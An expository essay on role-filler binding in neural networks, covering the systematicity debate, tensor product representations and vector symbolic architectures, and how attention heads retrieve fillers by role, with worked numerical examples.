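# Role-filler binding in attention-based neural networks, and whether attention supplies compositionality

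## What role-filler binding is and what is being asked of attention

A role-filler binding is a record of which thing (the filler) occupies which place (the role) in a structure. Different fillers can occupy the same role in different cases. For example, the words *attacked*, *alligator* and *python* name an event and two animals, but the words alone don't determine which animal attacked the other. Assigning each word a role does, such as when *attacked* is the action, *python* is the agent (the one that acts) and *alligator* is the patient (the one acted upon). Swapping the animals' roles reverses the event without changing the words.

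Any system that understands sentences or reasons about who did what must somehow record which filler goes with which role. An ordinary computer program uses named variables. An artificial neural network holds only patterns of numbers, and it is much less obvious where in those numbers a binding could be stored. One candidate is attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models.

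### The claim about attention

The python example comes from *Replay and compositional computation* (2022), a paper by Kurth-Nelson, Behrens and colleagues that is mostly about replay in the brain. Replay is a rapid sequence of activity in the hippocampus, a region central to memory, and it often retraces a path an animal has taken. Neuroscientists first interpreted replay as rehearsal, and later as a way of simulating what might happen next. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues conjecture that a replay sequence can also work rather like a statement, stringing together several items that are each tagged with a role. Such a sequence could yield knowledge that none of its parts contains. For example, someone who knows that a laptop contains a certain processor, and that the processor draws 30 watts, can conclude that the laptop draws at least 30 watts.

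The conjecture rests on two types of composability. In the first, roles and fillers are independent, so a new filler can take an old role. A person who understands *airport* as the starting point of a drive home can immediately understand *aquarium* in the same role. In the second, role-bound fillers can combine in many arrangements to form new compounds, so a small stock of elements gives a potentially infinite range of structures. The arrangement itself can be new, just as a sentence can have a grammatical structure its writer has never used before. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also suggest that a compound could serve as a single element in a larger one. In "the keeper saw the python attack the alligator", the whole attack fills the role of the thing seen.

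For the first type, they review some direct evidence from people. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants learned that eight objects formed two sequences of four. The researchers trained decoders on brain recordings to recognise a position, such as second, regardless of which object held it, and tested the decoders on objects left out of the training. During rest, the participants' brains replayed the objects in order, and a signal for each object's position and sequence accompanied it at a lag of about 50 milliseconds. *Reasoning with programs in replay* (Veselic, Mohsen and colleagues, 2025), a later study from an overlapping group, found a similar pattern while people worked through short programs in their heads. Steps of the program reactivated in fast sequences, together with signals for the operation that belonged to each step. Both studies bear on the theory of replay,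 but neither examines attention in artificial networks.

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues discuss attention in one short passage about lessons for AI, near the end of their 2022 paper. Attention mixes several inputs using weights that the network computes afresh from the current data. They observe that a role can produce weights that pick out its filler and so give access to the filler's contents. If the contents change, the same weights fetch the new contents. They conclude that attention "grants the first type of composability". They find it curious that attention-based networks, for all their successes, often fail at structured reasoning, "which depends on composing elements into compounds". They propose adding something like replay to them.

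The first half of the claim is supported by an argument and the second half by two citations, but there is no explanation of why a network with the first type of composability should lack the second type.

### The evidence cited for the failure

Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, asked whether language models represent the meanings of words as people do. The most relevant of their own tests used two-word phrases. Murphy had shown in 1988 that people attach some properties to a phrase that they attach to neither word alone. For example, people think that empty stores lose money, but not that stores or empty things in general do. For 15 such phrases, Lake and Murphy measured the probability that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, assigned to the property after the phrase itself and after alternatives such as "regular stores", "crowded stores" and "empty things".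 The property was most probable after the original phrase in 7 of the 15 cases. In the other cases, GPT-2 made errors such as assigning a higher probability to losing money after "regular stores" than after "empty stores", and to rust after "new saws" than after "ancient saws". The count was still 7 when they added a sentence of context. Some of the successes also look like weak evidence that GPT-2 combines the meanings of the words, since one of them was "Russian novels are written in Russian".

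This is a kind of composition, but "empty" and "stores" cannot swap places the way the python and the alligator can. A model may also answer wrongly because it knows too little about stores, even if it combines the words correctly.

An experiment by Ruis and colleagues, which Lake and Murphy review, comes closer. An agent in a simple grid world learned to follow instructions to walk to a target. During training, targets lay in every direction except southwest. When the target lay to the southwest, the agent got 0% right. It often walked the correct number of steps west or south, but could not do both. Yet its attention maps suggested that it had located the target. A single small network thus showed the split that Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe, failing to combine two familiar behaviours even though its attention had apparently found the target.

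Other results in the same review are more mixed. Agents that had learned to lift some objects but only to find others could then lift those others too. But agents that had learned "not" with some kinds of object had trouble applying it to new kinds. They were right less than half the time in a two-dimensional world after training with 20 kinds, and between 60% and 80% of the time in a richer three-dimensional world.

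The other citation, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), is a magazine article. Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, the openings of short everyday stories and judged its continuations. In one, a thirsty person with a cold drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, Janet wants to buy Jack a top and Penny advises against it. In GPT-3's continuation, Penny says that Jack has a top and then that he will get one, so her advice no longer makes sense. The Janet story involves keeping track of who has what and who is advising whom, but most of the others depend on common knowledge about furniture, clothing or drinks.

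The full record of the tests is a poor basis for claiming how often such networks fail. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, list 157 runs, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those that the game handled well. They call the totals "essentially meaningless". Two years later, Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, ran 80 of the examples on a newer GPT-3 and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The newer version made subtler errors and strayed off topic less, but it got wrong a sum about frogs on a log that the older version had got right.

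So the cited evidence is weaker than the claim it supports. It concerns models several generations older than those of late 2026, and most of it tests word meaning or common sense. None of it compares networks with and without attention, so it can't show what effect attention in particular has. The remark about failures is best read as a fair impression of the situation around 2020, which later tests could confirm or overturn.

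### Why structure in networks is a disputed matter

The worry behind the remark is much older than transformers. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple connected units. They contrasted it with what they called the classical view, on which thinking consists of operations on symbols that combine into larger expressions according to a syntax. On that view, a thought has parts in the way that a sentence has words. The networks connectionists then proposed had nodes and weighted connections, but no such parts.

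Their main argument starts from systematicity, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, explains why this favours structured thoughts. He imagines a mind that has a separate symbol with no parts for each thought, such as a heart for "John loves Mary" and a club for "Mary loves John". Such a mind could lose the heart and keep the club, because nothing connects them. A mind that builds both thoughts from the same three concepts and the same construction cannot lose one without the other. Likewise, anyone who can think that John introduced Mary to Bob can also think the five other thoughts formed by rearranging the three people among the three roles.

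None of this requires thought to be perfectly systematic. Aizawa notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that nobody knows exactly how systematic language is, and that Fodor thought even a little systematicity would be a problem for his rivals.

Connectionists could reply that a network might have structured representations too, but Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this. They accepted that a network can implement a symbol system, just as transistors can, but argued that the symbols would then explain systematicity and the network would only be the material they run on. According to *Systematicity redux*, the resulting dilemma is that connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought, in which case it offers no alternative to one. Much of the interest in attention comes from the hope of avoiding both outcomes. If attention can match roles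 to fillers by degrees, using learned vectors rather than hand-built symbols, then perhaps a network can have structure without implementing a symbol system. One early proposal of this kind, the tensor product representation, stores a structure as a sum of products of role vectors and filler vectors.

The original argument has a gap, though, and it matters for anything one might find inside a trained network. In a compositional system, the parts of a whole and the way they combine determine what the whole means. Aizawa pointed out that a system can have this property and still not be systematic. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) retells the argument. A machine could have separate symbols for John, Mary, Jane and "loves", and a program that lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary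 loves Jane" but none of the three reversed. Every sentence it writes is a proper compound with meaningful parts, yet it cannot represent Mary's loving John. A recursive grammar would not close the gap. It guarantees that a machine that can express a sentence can also express its negation, and the negation of that, but not that the machine can express the sentence with John and Mary swapped.

Finding neat role-bound representations inside a transformer would not prove that it handles new combinations reliably. It would also be unreasonable to demand that the architecture alone guarantee systematic behaviour, because by Aizawa's standard the classical architecture does not guarantee it either. Eponon and colleagues are more critical, arguing that transformers permit systematic behaviour without requiring it, and that the training methods that improve matters are patches on a design that does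 not favour such behaviour. They may be right that the architecture does not explain systematic behaviour, but this proves little about what transformers can do. A network that becomes systematic through training is still systematic, and how far training takes it has to be measured.

Gareth Evans, a philosopher of language, suggested a way to measure compositionality. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, describe his toy language of ten names and ten predicates, which yields a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another might have memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. The two would behave alike on those hundred sentences. To tell them apart, one can teach each speaker a single sentence containing a new name and see whether they understand the other sentences that the name makes possible.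 One can also examine their internal workings, but this is mostly impractical with people, so the study of compositionality has relied on behaviour. Researchers can use both methods with a transformer, because they can read and alter every number in it.

### How a transformer works

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Within each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already at that position. This running total is called the residual stream, and because each layer adds to it, information from early layers can remain available to later ones.

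Each layer's attention has several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from every token's current vector. To update a position, the head compares that position's query with the keys at all the positions it can access. It gives better matches larger weights, which sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. When one key matches far better than the rest, the result is nearly a copy of that key's value. Training determines how the network computes queries, keys and values, but the attention weights also depend on the input.

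Suppose a language model must continue the text "The python attacked the alligator. The attacker was the". At the last position, an attention head could form a query that matches whatever is marked as the agent of the attack, and the corresponding value would supply *python*. If *crocodile* replaced *python* in the first sentence, the same query would retrieve *crocodile*. This example illustrates Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' argument, which seems sound as far as it goes.

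This works only if there is a mark for the query to match. A transformer with no information about word order, whose heads could see the whole sentence, would compute the same vector for *python* whether the python attacked or was attacked, because it would have only an unordered set of three words. Transformers that model language therefore need some source of information about order, but order alone does not determine role. In "the alligator was attacked by the python", for example, the agent comes last.

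In GPT-style language models, each position has access only to itself and to earlier positions. In "The python attacked the alligator", the vector at *python* therefore cannot reflect the verb that follows it. The model has to record the binding at a later position, for instance at *attacked*, where a head can attend to the noun and copy it in, or else work out the roles later from word order. In either case, other parts of the network must do the binding before a head can perform unbinding, which is the retrieval of a filler by its role.

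Researchers have two main tools for finding out whether a trained network does anything of this kind. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information, such as "agent" or "patient", from the network's internal vectors. If the probe also works on nouns it wasn't trained on, the network probably represents the role separately from the filler. Liu and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their brain recordings. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

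Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular part of its internal activity to produce an answer. A researcher runs the model on "the python attacked the alligator" and "the alligator attacked the python", copies part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the model's answer about the attacker changes. If it does, the copied activity affects the answer, although a single swap may not show whether that activity carries the role, the animal or both.

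### Three separate questions

"Does attention give networks compositionality?" runs together three questions that could have different answers.

Can attention retrieve a filler by its role? This question concerns the attention mechanism and the vectors it works on. One can study it mathematically, then test whether heads in trained models retrieve fillers this way, how many bindings they can keep apart, and what happens when two fillers are similar.

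The question is whether attention-based networks can build compounds and reuse them. A network might answer "who attacked?" perfectly and still fail when the attack becomes part of something larger, as in "the keeper who saw the python attack the alligator called the vet". It has to treat the attack as a single unit while keeping track of who attacked whom, and do so for arrangements that were not in its training. The grid-world agent that could go west and south but not southwest failed at a very simple version of this.

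Does attention make either of these possible? A transformer also has feed-forward layers and a residual stream, and it is trained on an enormous amount of text. Any of these might contribute, so whether a model passes or fails tests of composition can't settle whether attention is responsible. To find out, researchers have to change or remove attention while holding the rest as steady as they can, and see which abilities the model loses.

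## Storing roles and fillers in vectors

Researchers had worked out ways to store role-filler bindings in vectors by the late 1980s, long before transformers. Their mathematics provides a standard for judging attention because it specifies exactly when retrieval succeeds, how it fails, and what it takes to nest one structure inside another.

Adding role and filler vectors together does not preserve which filler has which role. The sum of the vectors for *python*, *agent*, *alligator* and *patient* is the same whichever animal attacked. Most early networks avoided this by giving each role its own block of units, or slot. But a network with four slots can't store a fifth item. Different units also represent a python in the agent slot and a python in the patient slot, so what the network learns about pythons as agents does not carry over to pythons as patients.

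The best-known alternative is the tensor product representation. Smolensky (1990) developed it in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack on connectionism. Each filler has a vector **f** and each role has a vector **r**. Their tensor product, **f** ⊗ **r**, is the grid of numbers made by multiplying every element of **f** by every element of **r**. A structure is represented by the sum of these grids, one for each binding.

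Suppose that *python* is (1, 0), *alligator* is (0, 1), *agent* is (0.6, 0.8) and *patient* is (0.8, −0.6). Each grid then has two rows of two numbers:

| Stored item | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| python ⊗ agent | 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
| alligator ⊗ patient | 0, 0 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Sum: the python attacked the alligator | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Roles swapped: the alligator attacked the python | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |

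The two events now have different grids. To find who attacked in the first event, we multiply each row of its grid by the agent vector, element by element, and add the products. The first row gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and the second gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The answer is (1, 0), the vector for *python*. Multiplying by the patient vector instead gives (0, 1), the vector for *alligator*.

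Retrieval is exact here because the role vectors are orthonormal, which means that each has length one and the dot product of any two different ones is zero. Multiplying the sum by one role vector therefore returns that role's filler unchanged and cancels the others. This works for any filler, so a crocodile could replace the python without changing the roles. This is the first type of composability that Kurth-Nelson and colleagues credit to attention. Multiplying the sum by a filler vector instead returns the role that the filler occupies.

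Smolensky points out that the grid is identical to the connection weights a network would acquire if it used Hebbian learning, a simple rule for associating pairs of patterns, to learn to produce each filler from its role. Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, computes the same kind of sum, with keys as the roles and values as the fillers.

### What happens when roles overlap

If we change *patient* to (1, 0) and keep everything else the same, the role vectors still have length one, but their dot product is 0.6 instead of zero. The event's grid becomes (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). Multiplying it by the agent vector gives (1, 0.6), which is the python vector plus 0.6 times the alligator vector. This mixing of one filler into another is called crosstalk. Smolensky proved that when role vectors have equal lengths, the share of each wrong filler equals the cosine of the angle between its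 role vector and the one used for retrieval.

Multiplying by a different vector can remove the crosstalk. In the example, (0, 1.25) has a product of 1 with *agent* and 0 with *patient*, so it retrieves the python exactly. Such vectors exist whenever each role has a single filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. But the right vector for retrieving the agent depends on all the other roles in use, so a network has to compute or learn it. The number of independent roles also can't exceed the number of dimensions, so with two-dimensional role vectors, *attacked* can't be added in a third role without some crosstalk.

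A network that retrieves with the plain role vectors degrades gradually as it stores more bindings. Smolensky calculated the rate for role vectors pointing in random directions. In *N* dimensions, the average crosstalk between two roles is about √(2/(π(*N* − 1))). For 100 dimensions this is 0.08, so the total expected crosstalk equals the strength of the correct filler at about 13 bindings. Doubling that number of bindings takes roughly four times as many dimensions. The estimate is pessimistic because it adds the sizes of the errors, while in practice positive and negative errors partly cancel.

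Some overlap between role vectors may even be desirable. Smolensky (1988) observes in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* that if similar roles have similar vectors, a network can apply what it learns about one role to another. For example, the agent of an attack and the agent of a chase should plausibly have similar vectors. So the best role vectors for accurate retrieval may not be the best for learning.

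A second kind of confusion occurs even with orthonormal roles. Suppose the same grid stores two events, "the python attacked the alligator" and "the keeper fed the goat". The agent role returns the sum of the python and keeper vectors, and the patient role returns the sum of the alligator and goat vectors. The grid doesn't record which agent belongs with which patient, so it would be identical if the python had attacked the goat and the keeper had fed the alligator. Smolensky gives a similar example with pairs of letters, and shows that more specific roles avoid the problem. If the python fills a role like "attacker of the alligator", it cannot be confused with whoever fed the goat. But such a role is itself a structure made from a relation and another filler.

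### Putting one structure inside another

The second type of composability requires a compound to serve as a filler, which tensor products allow directly. Let **E** be the grid for the python's attack. The representation of "the ranger saw the python attack the alligator" is then **E** ⊗ *seen*, which binds **E** to the role of the thing seen, plus a binding for the ranger as the one who saw. Unbinding *seen* returns the whole event, and unbinding *agent* from that returns the python. Any crosstalk from the first unbinding carries over into the second.

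The ranger is a simple filler and the attack is a grid, so their bindings have different sizes and cannot be added. One remedy is to bind the ranger to a dummy role first, which makes the sizes match.

The main problem is how quickly the representation grows with each level of nesting. Suppose that fillers have 100 dimensions and roles have 10. A single event, such as "The python attacked the alligator", then takes 100 × 10 = 1,000 numbers. "The ranger saw the python attack the alligator" has a depth of two and takes 100 × 10² = 10,000. "The vet heard that the ranger saw the python attack the alligator" has a depth of three and takes 100 × 10³ = 100,000, and each further level multiplies the total by ten. Some early networks that Smolensky reviews reduced the number of units by discarding many of the products.

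Vector symbolic architectures do this more systematically, by compressing every product back to the size of the original vectors. In the 1990s Tony Plate developed one of the best known, holographic reduced representations, which uses circular convolution to add up the grid's entries along diagonals that wrap around at the edges. In the example with orthonormal roles, the grid had rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Adding the top-left entry to the bottom-right gives 0, and adding the other two gives 1.6, so the grid becomes the vector (0, 1.6). Swapping the roles gives (1.6, 0) instead.

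Retrieval uses a related operation that approximately undoes the convolution. Applied to (0, 1.6) with the agent role, it gives (1.28, 0.96), which is closer to the python's vector than to the alligator's but not equal to it. A clean-up memory then compares this noisy result with a list of known fillers and returns the best match. The margin between matches is very small in two dimensions, so practical systems use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where random vectors are nearly orthogonal and the noise rarely changes the best match. Other vector symbolic architectures use different operations, such as multiplying vectors element by element, but they also keep the vector size fixed and make retrieval noisy.

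With this method, the vector for the vet's report of the ranger's sighting contains no more numbers than the vector for *python*. But a vector of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information, and noise builds up as structures become larger and deeper. The clean-up memory can restore a familiar filler such as *python*, but it has no entry for an event the system has never encountered, which is where composition matters most. The system must either store each new compound in the memory as it builds it or keep unbinding, with the noise growing, until it reaches a familiar filler.

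### Whether the parts are really there

Smolensky meant tensor products as a way out of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, since tensor products have roles and fillers but no symbols written side by side. Fodor and McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published 1990) that the parts of such a representation are not actually present in it.

For Fodor and McLaughlin, one representation is a classical constituent of another only if it is present whenever the whole is present, as the word "Jack" is whenever someone writes "Jack loves Jill". The grid for the python's attack does not meet this condition, because the units that hold the grid do not also display the python's vector. According to Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, Fodor and McLaughlin's main worry was that absent parts can't cause anything. No process can then respond to them, so the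 supposed structure explains nothing about what the network does.

They added that a vector has no unique set of parts. For example, the grid with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) stores *python* as agent and *alligator* as patient. Binding a filler (0.6, 0.8) to a role (1, 0) and a filler (0.8, −0.6) to a role (0, 1) would produce the same grid, so the four numbers alone don't determine which reading is correct.

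Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, answers that a network's wiring determines which reading is correct. A classical system faces the same question, since something has to make it split "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces and not into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". This seems right, because it is a fact about a network which role vectors it uses for retrieval, and those vectors determine which fillers it gets out. But it also means that one cannot tell what a vector stores from the vector alone.

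*Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (van Gelder, 1989) distinguishes two kinds of compositionality. In concatenative compositionality, the whole contains its parts, as a written sentence contains words. Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for building wholes from parts and recovering the parts from the wholes. Van Gelder's example is Gödel numbering, which codes logical formulas as numbers. If the code for "not" is 3 and the code for the sentence P is 5, the code for "not P" is 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Neither 3 nor 5 appears among the digits of 1944, but both can be recovered by factoring it. Van Gelder also counts tensor products as functionally compositional.

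Factoring is an extra step, and Fodor and McLaughlin could object that the parts have effects only after something extracts them. Smolensky answers that a network can process a structure without taking it apart. In the python example, a single matrix with rows (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, −0.96) exchanges the agent and patient roles. Multiplying the grid for "the python attacked the alligator" by this matrix gives the grid for "the alligator attacked the python". The same matrix works for any two fillers, and the calculation never identifies the animals. Smolensky proved in 1990 that similar matrices can extract the left or right half of a tree-shaped structure or join two trees. He extended this result in *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (2012), which shows that one matrix can perform any sequence of operations of this kind from a basic set in a single step. He concludes that the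 network computes a symbolic function, but that no step-by-step procedure over symbols describes how it does so.

So structure can affect processing without the parts being separately present, at least for these operations. Aydede notes that Fodor and McLaughlin never showed otherwise, and that they treated an empirical claim as obvious. But van Gelder conceded that his side had barely begun to build such processes, and thought the best objection was that they might prove infeasible for anything as complex as human thought. One can also accept the mathematics but deny that it offers an alternative to classical symbols. Aydede argues that a system with structured representations, and processes sensitive to that structure, has a language of thought however it stores the parts.

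Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that one could equally well wire a network to represent "*a* loves *b*" but not "*b* loves *a*", and the mathematics does not resolve this objection. Guarini replies that this is true of networks in general but not of Smolensky's, which can bind any filler to any role. But Smolensky's networks have this property because he designed them to have it. Whether an ordinary network acquires anything similar by training is a separate question that experiments can address.

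### Looking for tensor products in a trained network

In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019), Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, looked for role-filler structure in a network that nobody had designed to have it. They trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time, on SCAN, an artificial task of translating commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left" means to turn left twice and then jump. The network's encoder compressed each command into a vector of 100 numbers, and its decoder produced the actions from that vector. The network got 98.47% of the test commands right.

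The researchers then trained a second network, called ROLE, to imitate the encoder's vectors with tensor products. ROLE learned a vector for each word, 50 role vectors, and which role to give each word. The researchers did not specify what the roles should be. ROLE added up the tensor products and converted the sum to 100 numbers with a fixed linear formula. To test ROLE, the researchers gave its vectors to the original decoder, which produced the correct actions 94.83% of the time. Roles designed by hand did much worse. Numbering the words from left to right gave 6.68%, and using positions in a syntactic tree gave 4.31%. The best hand-designed scheme, which defined each word's role by its neighbours, gave 44.00%.

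The learned roles were also partly interpretable. In commands of the form "do this after that", the last word before "after" always had role 8 and the last word of the command always had role 46. "Twice" or "thrice" can appear in either position. The researchers wrote rules for assigning roles, and these rules exactly matched ROLE's choices for 98.7% of the test commands.

Soulos and colleagues edited the encoder's own vectors to test whether the decoder uses the individual parts, which a good imitation does not establish. For example, they took the vector for "jump opposite left", subtracted the product for "opposite" in its role, and added the product for "around" in the same role. The decoder should then repeat "turn left, jump" four times. Such edits had the predicted effect with high accuracy, even when the researchers made several in a row. This is the best evidence against the claim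 that absent parts can't cause anything, because the vector for "opposite" does not appear explicitly anywhere in the encoding, yet removing its contribution changes the output as the role-filler description predicts.

The result does not prove that the network's roles and fillers are independent, as the first type of composability requires. Role 30 occurred only with the word "and", so that role and its filler can't be told apart. The researchers never exchanged "and" for "after", because that would have changed the roles of many other words. When a smaller edit changed the role of another word, they adjusted that word too. ROLE chooses roles with its own recurrent network, which may do some of the analysis of the command instead of the encoder under study. A different set of roles might also fit equally well, so the objection about unique parts applies here too.

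A close fit also does not explain how the encoder turns words into such a vector, as Soulos and colleagues acknowledge. The test commands came from a random split of the data, so the experiment shows how the network represents commands like those it was trained on. It does not show that the network can handle new kinds of combination.

ROLE found much less evidence of compositional structure in networks trained on ordinary language. Soulos and colleagues applied it to four models that turn English sentences into single vectors. For three of the four, including InferSent, ROLE's error was of the same order as the error of a scheme that ignored structure by giving every word the same role. They took this as a lack of evidence for compositional structure, not as proof that there was none.

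They did not test ROLE on transformers, because it needs a single vector for the whole sentence and a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. Jawahar and colleagues had avoided this problem by applying an earlier version of the method to one summary vector from BERT, an early transformer. They found that roles based on tree positions fitted that vector better than roles based on word order. But a transformer does not have to represent a sentence with one vector, because its attention heads can use the vectors of individual tokens.

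## How attention retrieves a filler by its role

A tensor product stores its bindings in a grid of numbers, and multiplying the grid by a role vector retrieves a filler. Attention instead keeps a separate vector for each token and compares a query with all of them to retrieve a filler. The two calculations are closely related, and they are identical in a simplified form of attention.

Consider one attention head updating one position. It has a query **q** for that position, and a key **k**ⱼ and a value **v**ⱼ for each position *j* that it can access. It computes a weighted sum of the values:

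output = *w*₁**v**₁ + *w*₂**v**₂ + *w*₃**v**₃ + …

*w*ⱼ = exp(**q** · **k**ⱼ / √*d*) / [exp(**q** · **k**₁ / √*d*) + exp(**q** · **k**₂ / √*d*) + …]

Here *d* is the number of elements in each key. A position's score is the dot product of the query and that position's key, divided by √*d*. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score, which makes it positive, and divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the weights sum to one.

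In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) interprets this formula as unbinding, where the query is the role to look up, the keys are the stored roles, and the values are the fillers.

### A worked example

Take the words *python*, *attacked* and *alligator* from "The python attacked the alligator". Suppose the model has access to the whole sentence at once and earlier layers have already marked each word's role. A head must retrieve the agent, *python*. If its query has a score of 4 with the agent's key and 0 with the other two, the exponentials are about 54.6, 1 and 1. The agent's weight is 54.6/56.6, or about 0.965. If the agent's score is only 1, its weight drops to about 0.58.

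| Token | Role | Weight when the agent scores 4 | Weight when the agent scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| python | agent | 0.965 | 0.58 |
| attacked | action | 0.018 | 0.21 |
| alligator | patient | 0.018 | 0.21 |

The output is nearly a copy of the python's value when the score is higher, and a mixture in which the python's value is the largest part when the score is lower.

If *crocodile* replaces *python* and the key depends only on the role, the score is still 4 and the weights stay the same, so the output is 0.965 times the crocodile's value plus small amounts of the other two values. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had this behaviour in mind when they credited attention with the first type of composability.

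The condition on the key matters because the head computes the key and the value from the same token vector, which contains information about both the role and the animal. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that the query and key matrices control which positions a head copies from, while separate matrices control what it copies. So a key matrix can pick up the role and ignore the animal, while the value matrix does the reverse.

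But the architecture doesn't force them to do so. If the key also encodes some information about the animal, the crocodile's key might score only 1 because crocodiles were rarely agents in the training data. The crocodile would then get a weight of 0.58, even though it is the agent, just as the python was. The formula allows roles and fillers to be independent, but how independent they are depends on training.

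Changing a role's filler within a text causes a different problem. Suppose a correction adds *crocodile* as a second token with the agent mark, while *python* keeps its own. Both agents score 4, and each gets a weight of about 0.49. To retrieve only the crocodile, the model has to alter the python's mark or use other information, such as which token came later. The same weights retrieve new contents only if those contents replace the old ones at the same position.

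### Linear attention as unbinding

Without the softmax, and leaving aside the division by √*d*, each weight is the dot product of the query and a key, so the output is the sum of (**q** · **k**ⱼ)**v**ⱼ over all positions. Adding up the products **v**ⱼ ⊗ **k**ⱼ first and then multiplying the resulting matrix by **q** gives the same output, and this multiplication is tensor product unbinding.

The two orders give the same answer in the earlier example with orthonormal roles. Suppose the role vectors are the keys and the animal vectors are the values. If the head adds the products first, it gets the same grid as before, and the agent vector retrieves the python from it. If the head calculates the weights first, it gets 1 for the python and 0 for the alligator, so it again retrieves the python.

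*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that linear transformers are equivalent to fast weight programmers, apart from a step that normalises the output. In a fast weight programmer, a design from the early 1990s, one network continually rewrites the weights of another as it processes its input. In a linear transformer, the grid of value–key products serves as those changing weights. Schlag and colleagues add that Smolensky's roles and fillers "directly translate into keys and values". One difference is that Smolensky built his representations from a known symbolic structure, whereas these networks learn all the vectors. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), a review, therefore describes the additive version as a learnable form of tensor product representation.

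Smolensky's results on crosstalk also apply to linear attention, so a linear head with 64-dimensional keys can hold at most 64 bindings without interference. Practical linear transformers first apply a function to the queries and keys, which can change their number of dimensions, and the limit is then the new number.

Simple addition also makes the grid hard to correct. If the network stores *crocodile* under the agent role after *python*, the role returns the sum of the two. Schlag and colleagues therefore had their network retrieve the key's current value before storing a new one, and replace a proportion of the current value with the new value. The network learns to set this proportion based on the current input. With orthonormal keys, the agent role returns only *crocodile* if the proportion is 1, and an equal blend of both animals if it is 0.5.

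### What softmax changes

Softmax makes retrieval much less sensitive to overlap between roles. In the earlier example, the agent and patient vectors had a dot product of 0.6, so plain unbinding mixed some of the alligator into the python. Suppose a softmax head has the same two vectors as keys, and its query is long enough for the agent to score 4 and the patient 2.4. The weights are then 0.83 and 0.17. If the query is two and a half times as long, the scores are 10 and 6, and the weights are 0.98 and 0.02. So a network can suppress crosstalk by making its queries or keys longer, without moving the roles further apart. In linear unbinding, a longer query would strengthen the python and the alligator by the same factor, leaving their proportions unchanged.

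The softmax needs each score separately, so the head cannot add its bindings into one grid. Schlag and colleagues note that a standard transformer keeps every key and value it has computed, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Because the transformer never merges two bindings, the python and the crocodile could both remain available as agents.

Softmax gives every token some weight, so many low-scoring tokens can together take much of the weight away from the agent. In the example, a score of 4 was enough because only two other tokens competed. With 55 competitors that all score 0, the agent's weight falls to about one half, and with 1,000 it falls to about 5%. To get back to 0.965 among 1,000 competitors, the agent needs a score of about 10.2. The required score grows only with the logarithm of the number of competitors, so the problem is manageable for a head that separates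 roles well, though more serious for one that does not.

Because the weights must sum to one, the head returns something even when no token has the role. If the query is for the instrument of the attack and all three scores are 0, the output is an equal mixture of *python*, *attacked* and *alligator*. Linear attention without normalisation would return a vector of zeros, which a later layer could easily recognise as meaning that no token matched. A softmax head has to learn another way to signal this.

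### What the output leaves out

Even accurate retrieval loses information about the binding. An agent lookup in "The python attacked the alligator" and a patient lookup in "The alligator attacked the python" both retrieve the python. If the matching score is 4 and the values encode only the words, both lookups return the same vector, which is 0.965 times the python's value plus 0.018 times each of the others. That vector doesn't indicate whether the python attacked or was attacked.

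Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Neurocompositional computing*, regard this as a basic limit of the transformer. They describe a layer's attention weights as a graph whose links partly match the relations linguists find between words. Later layers receive the information that flowed along the links but not the graph itself, which "disappears" once the layer has used it. For the relation to last, the network would have to encode it in an activation vector.

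This is true of the weights, but the information can survive in other ways. The marks that guided the lookup are still in the residual stream at the position of *python*, so a later layer can repeat the lookup. A head also multiplies its weighted sum by an output matrix, which determines where in the stream the result is added.

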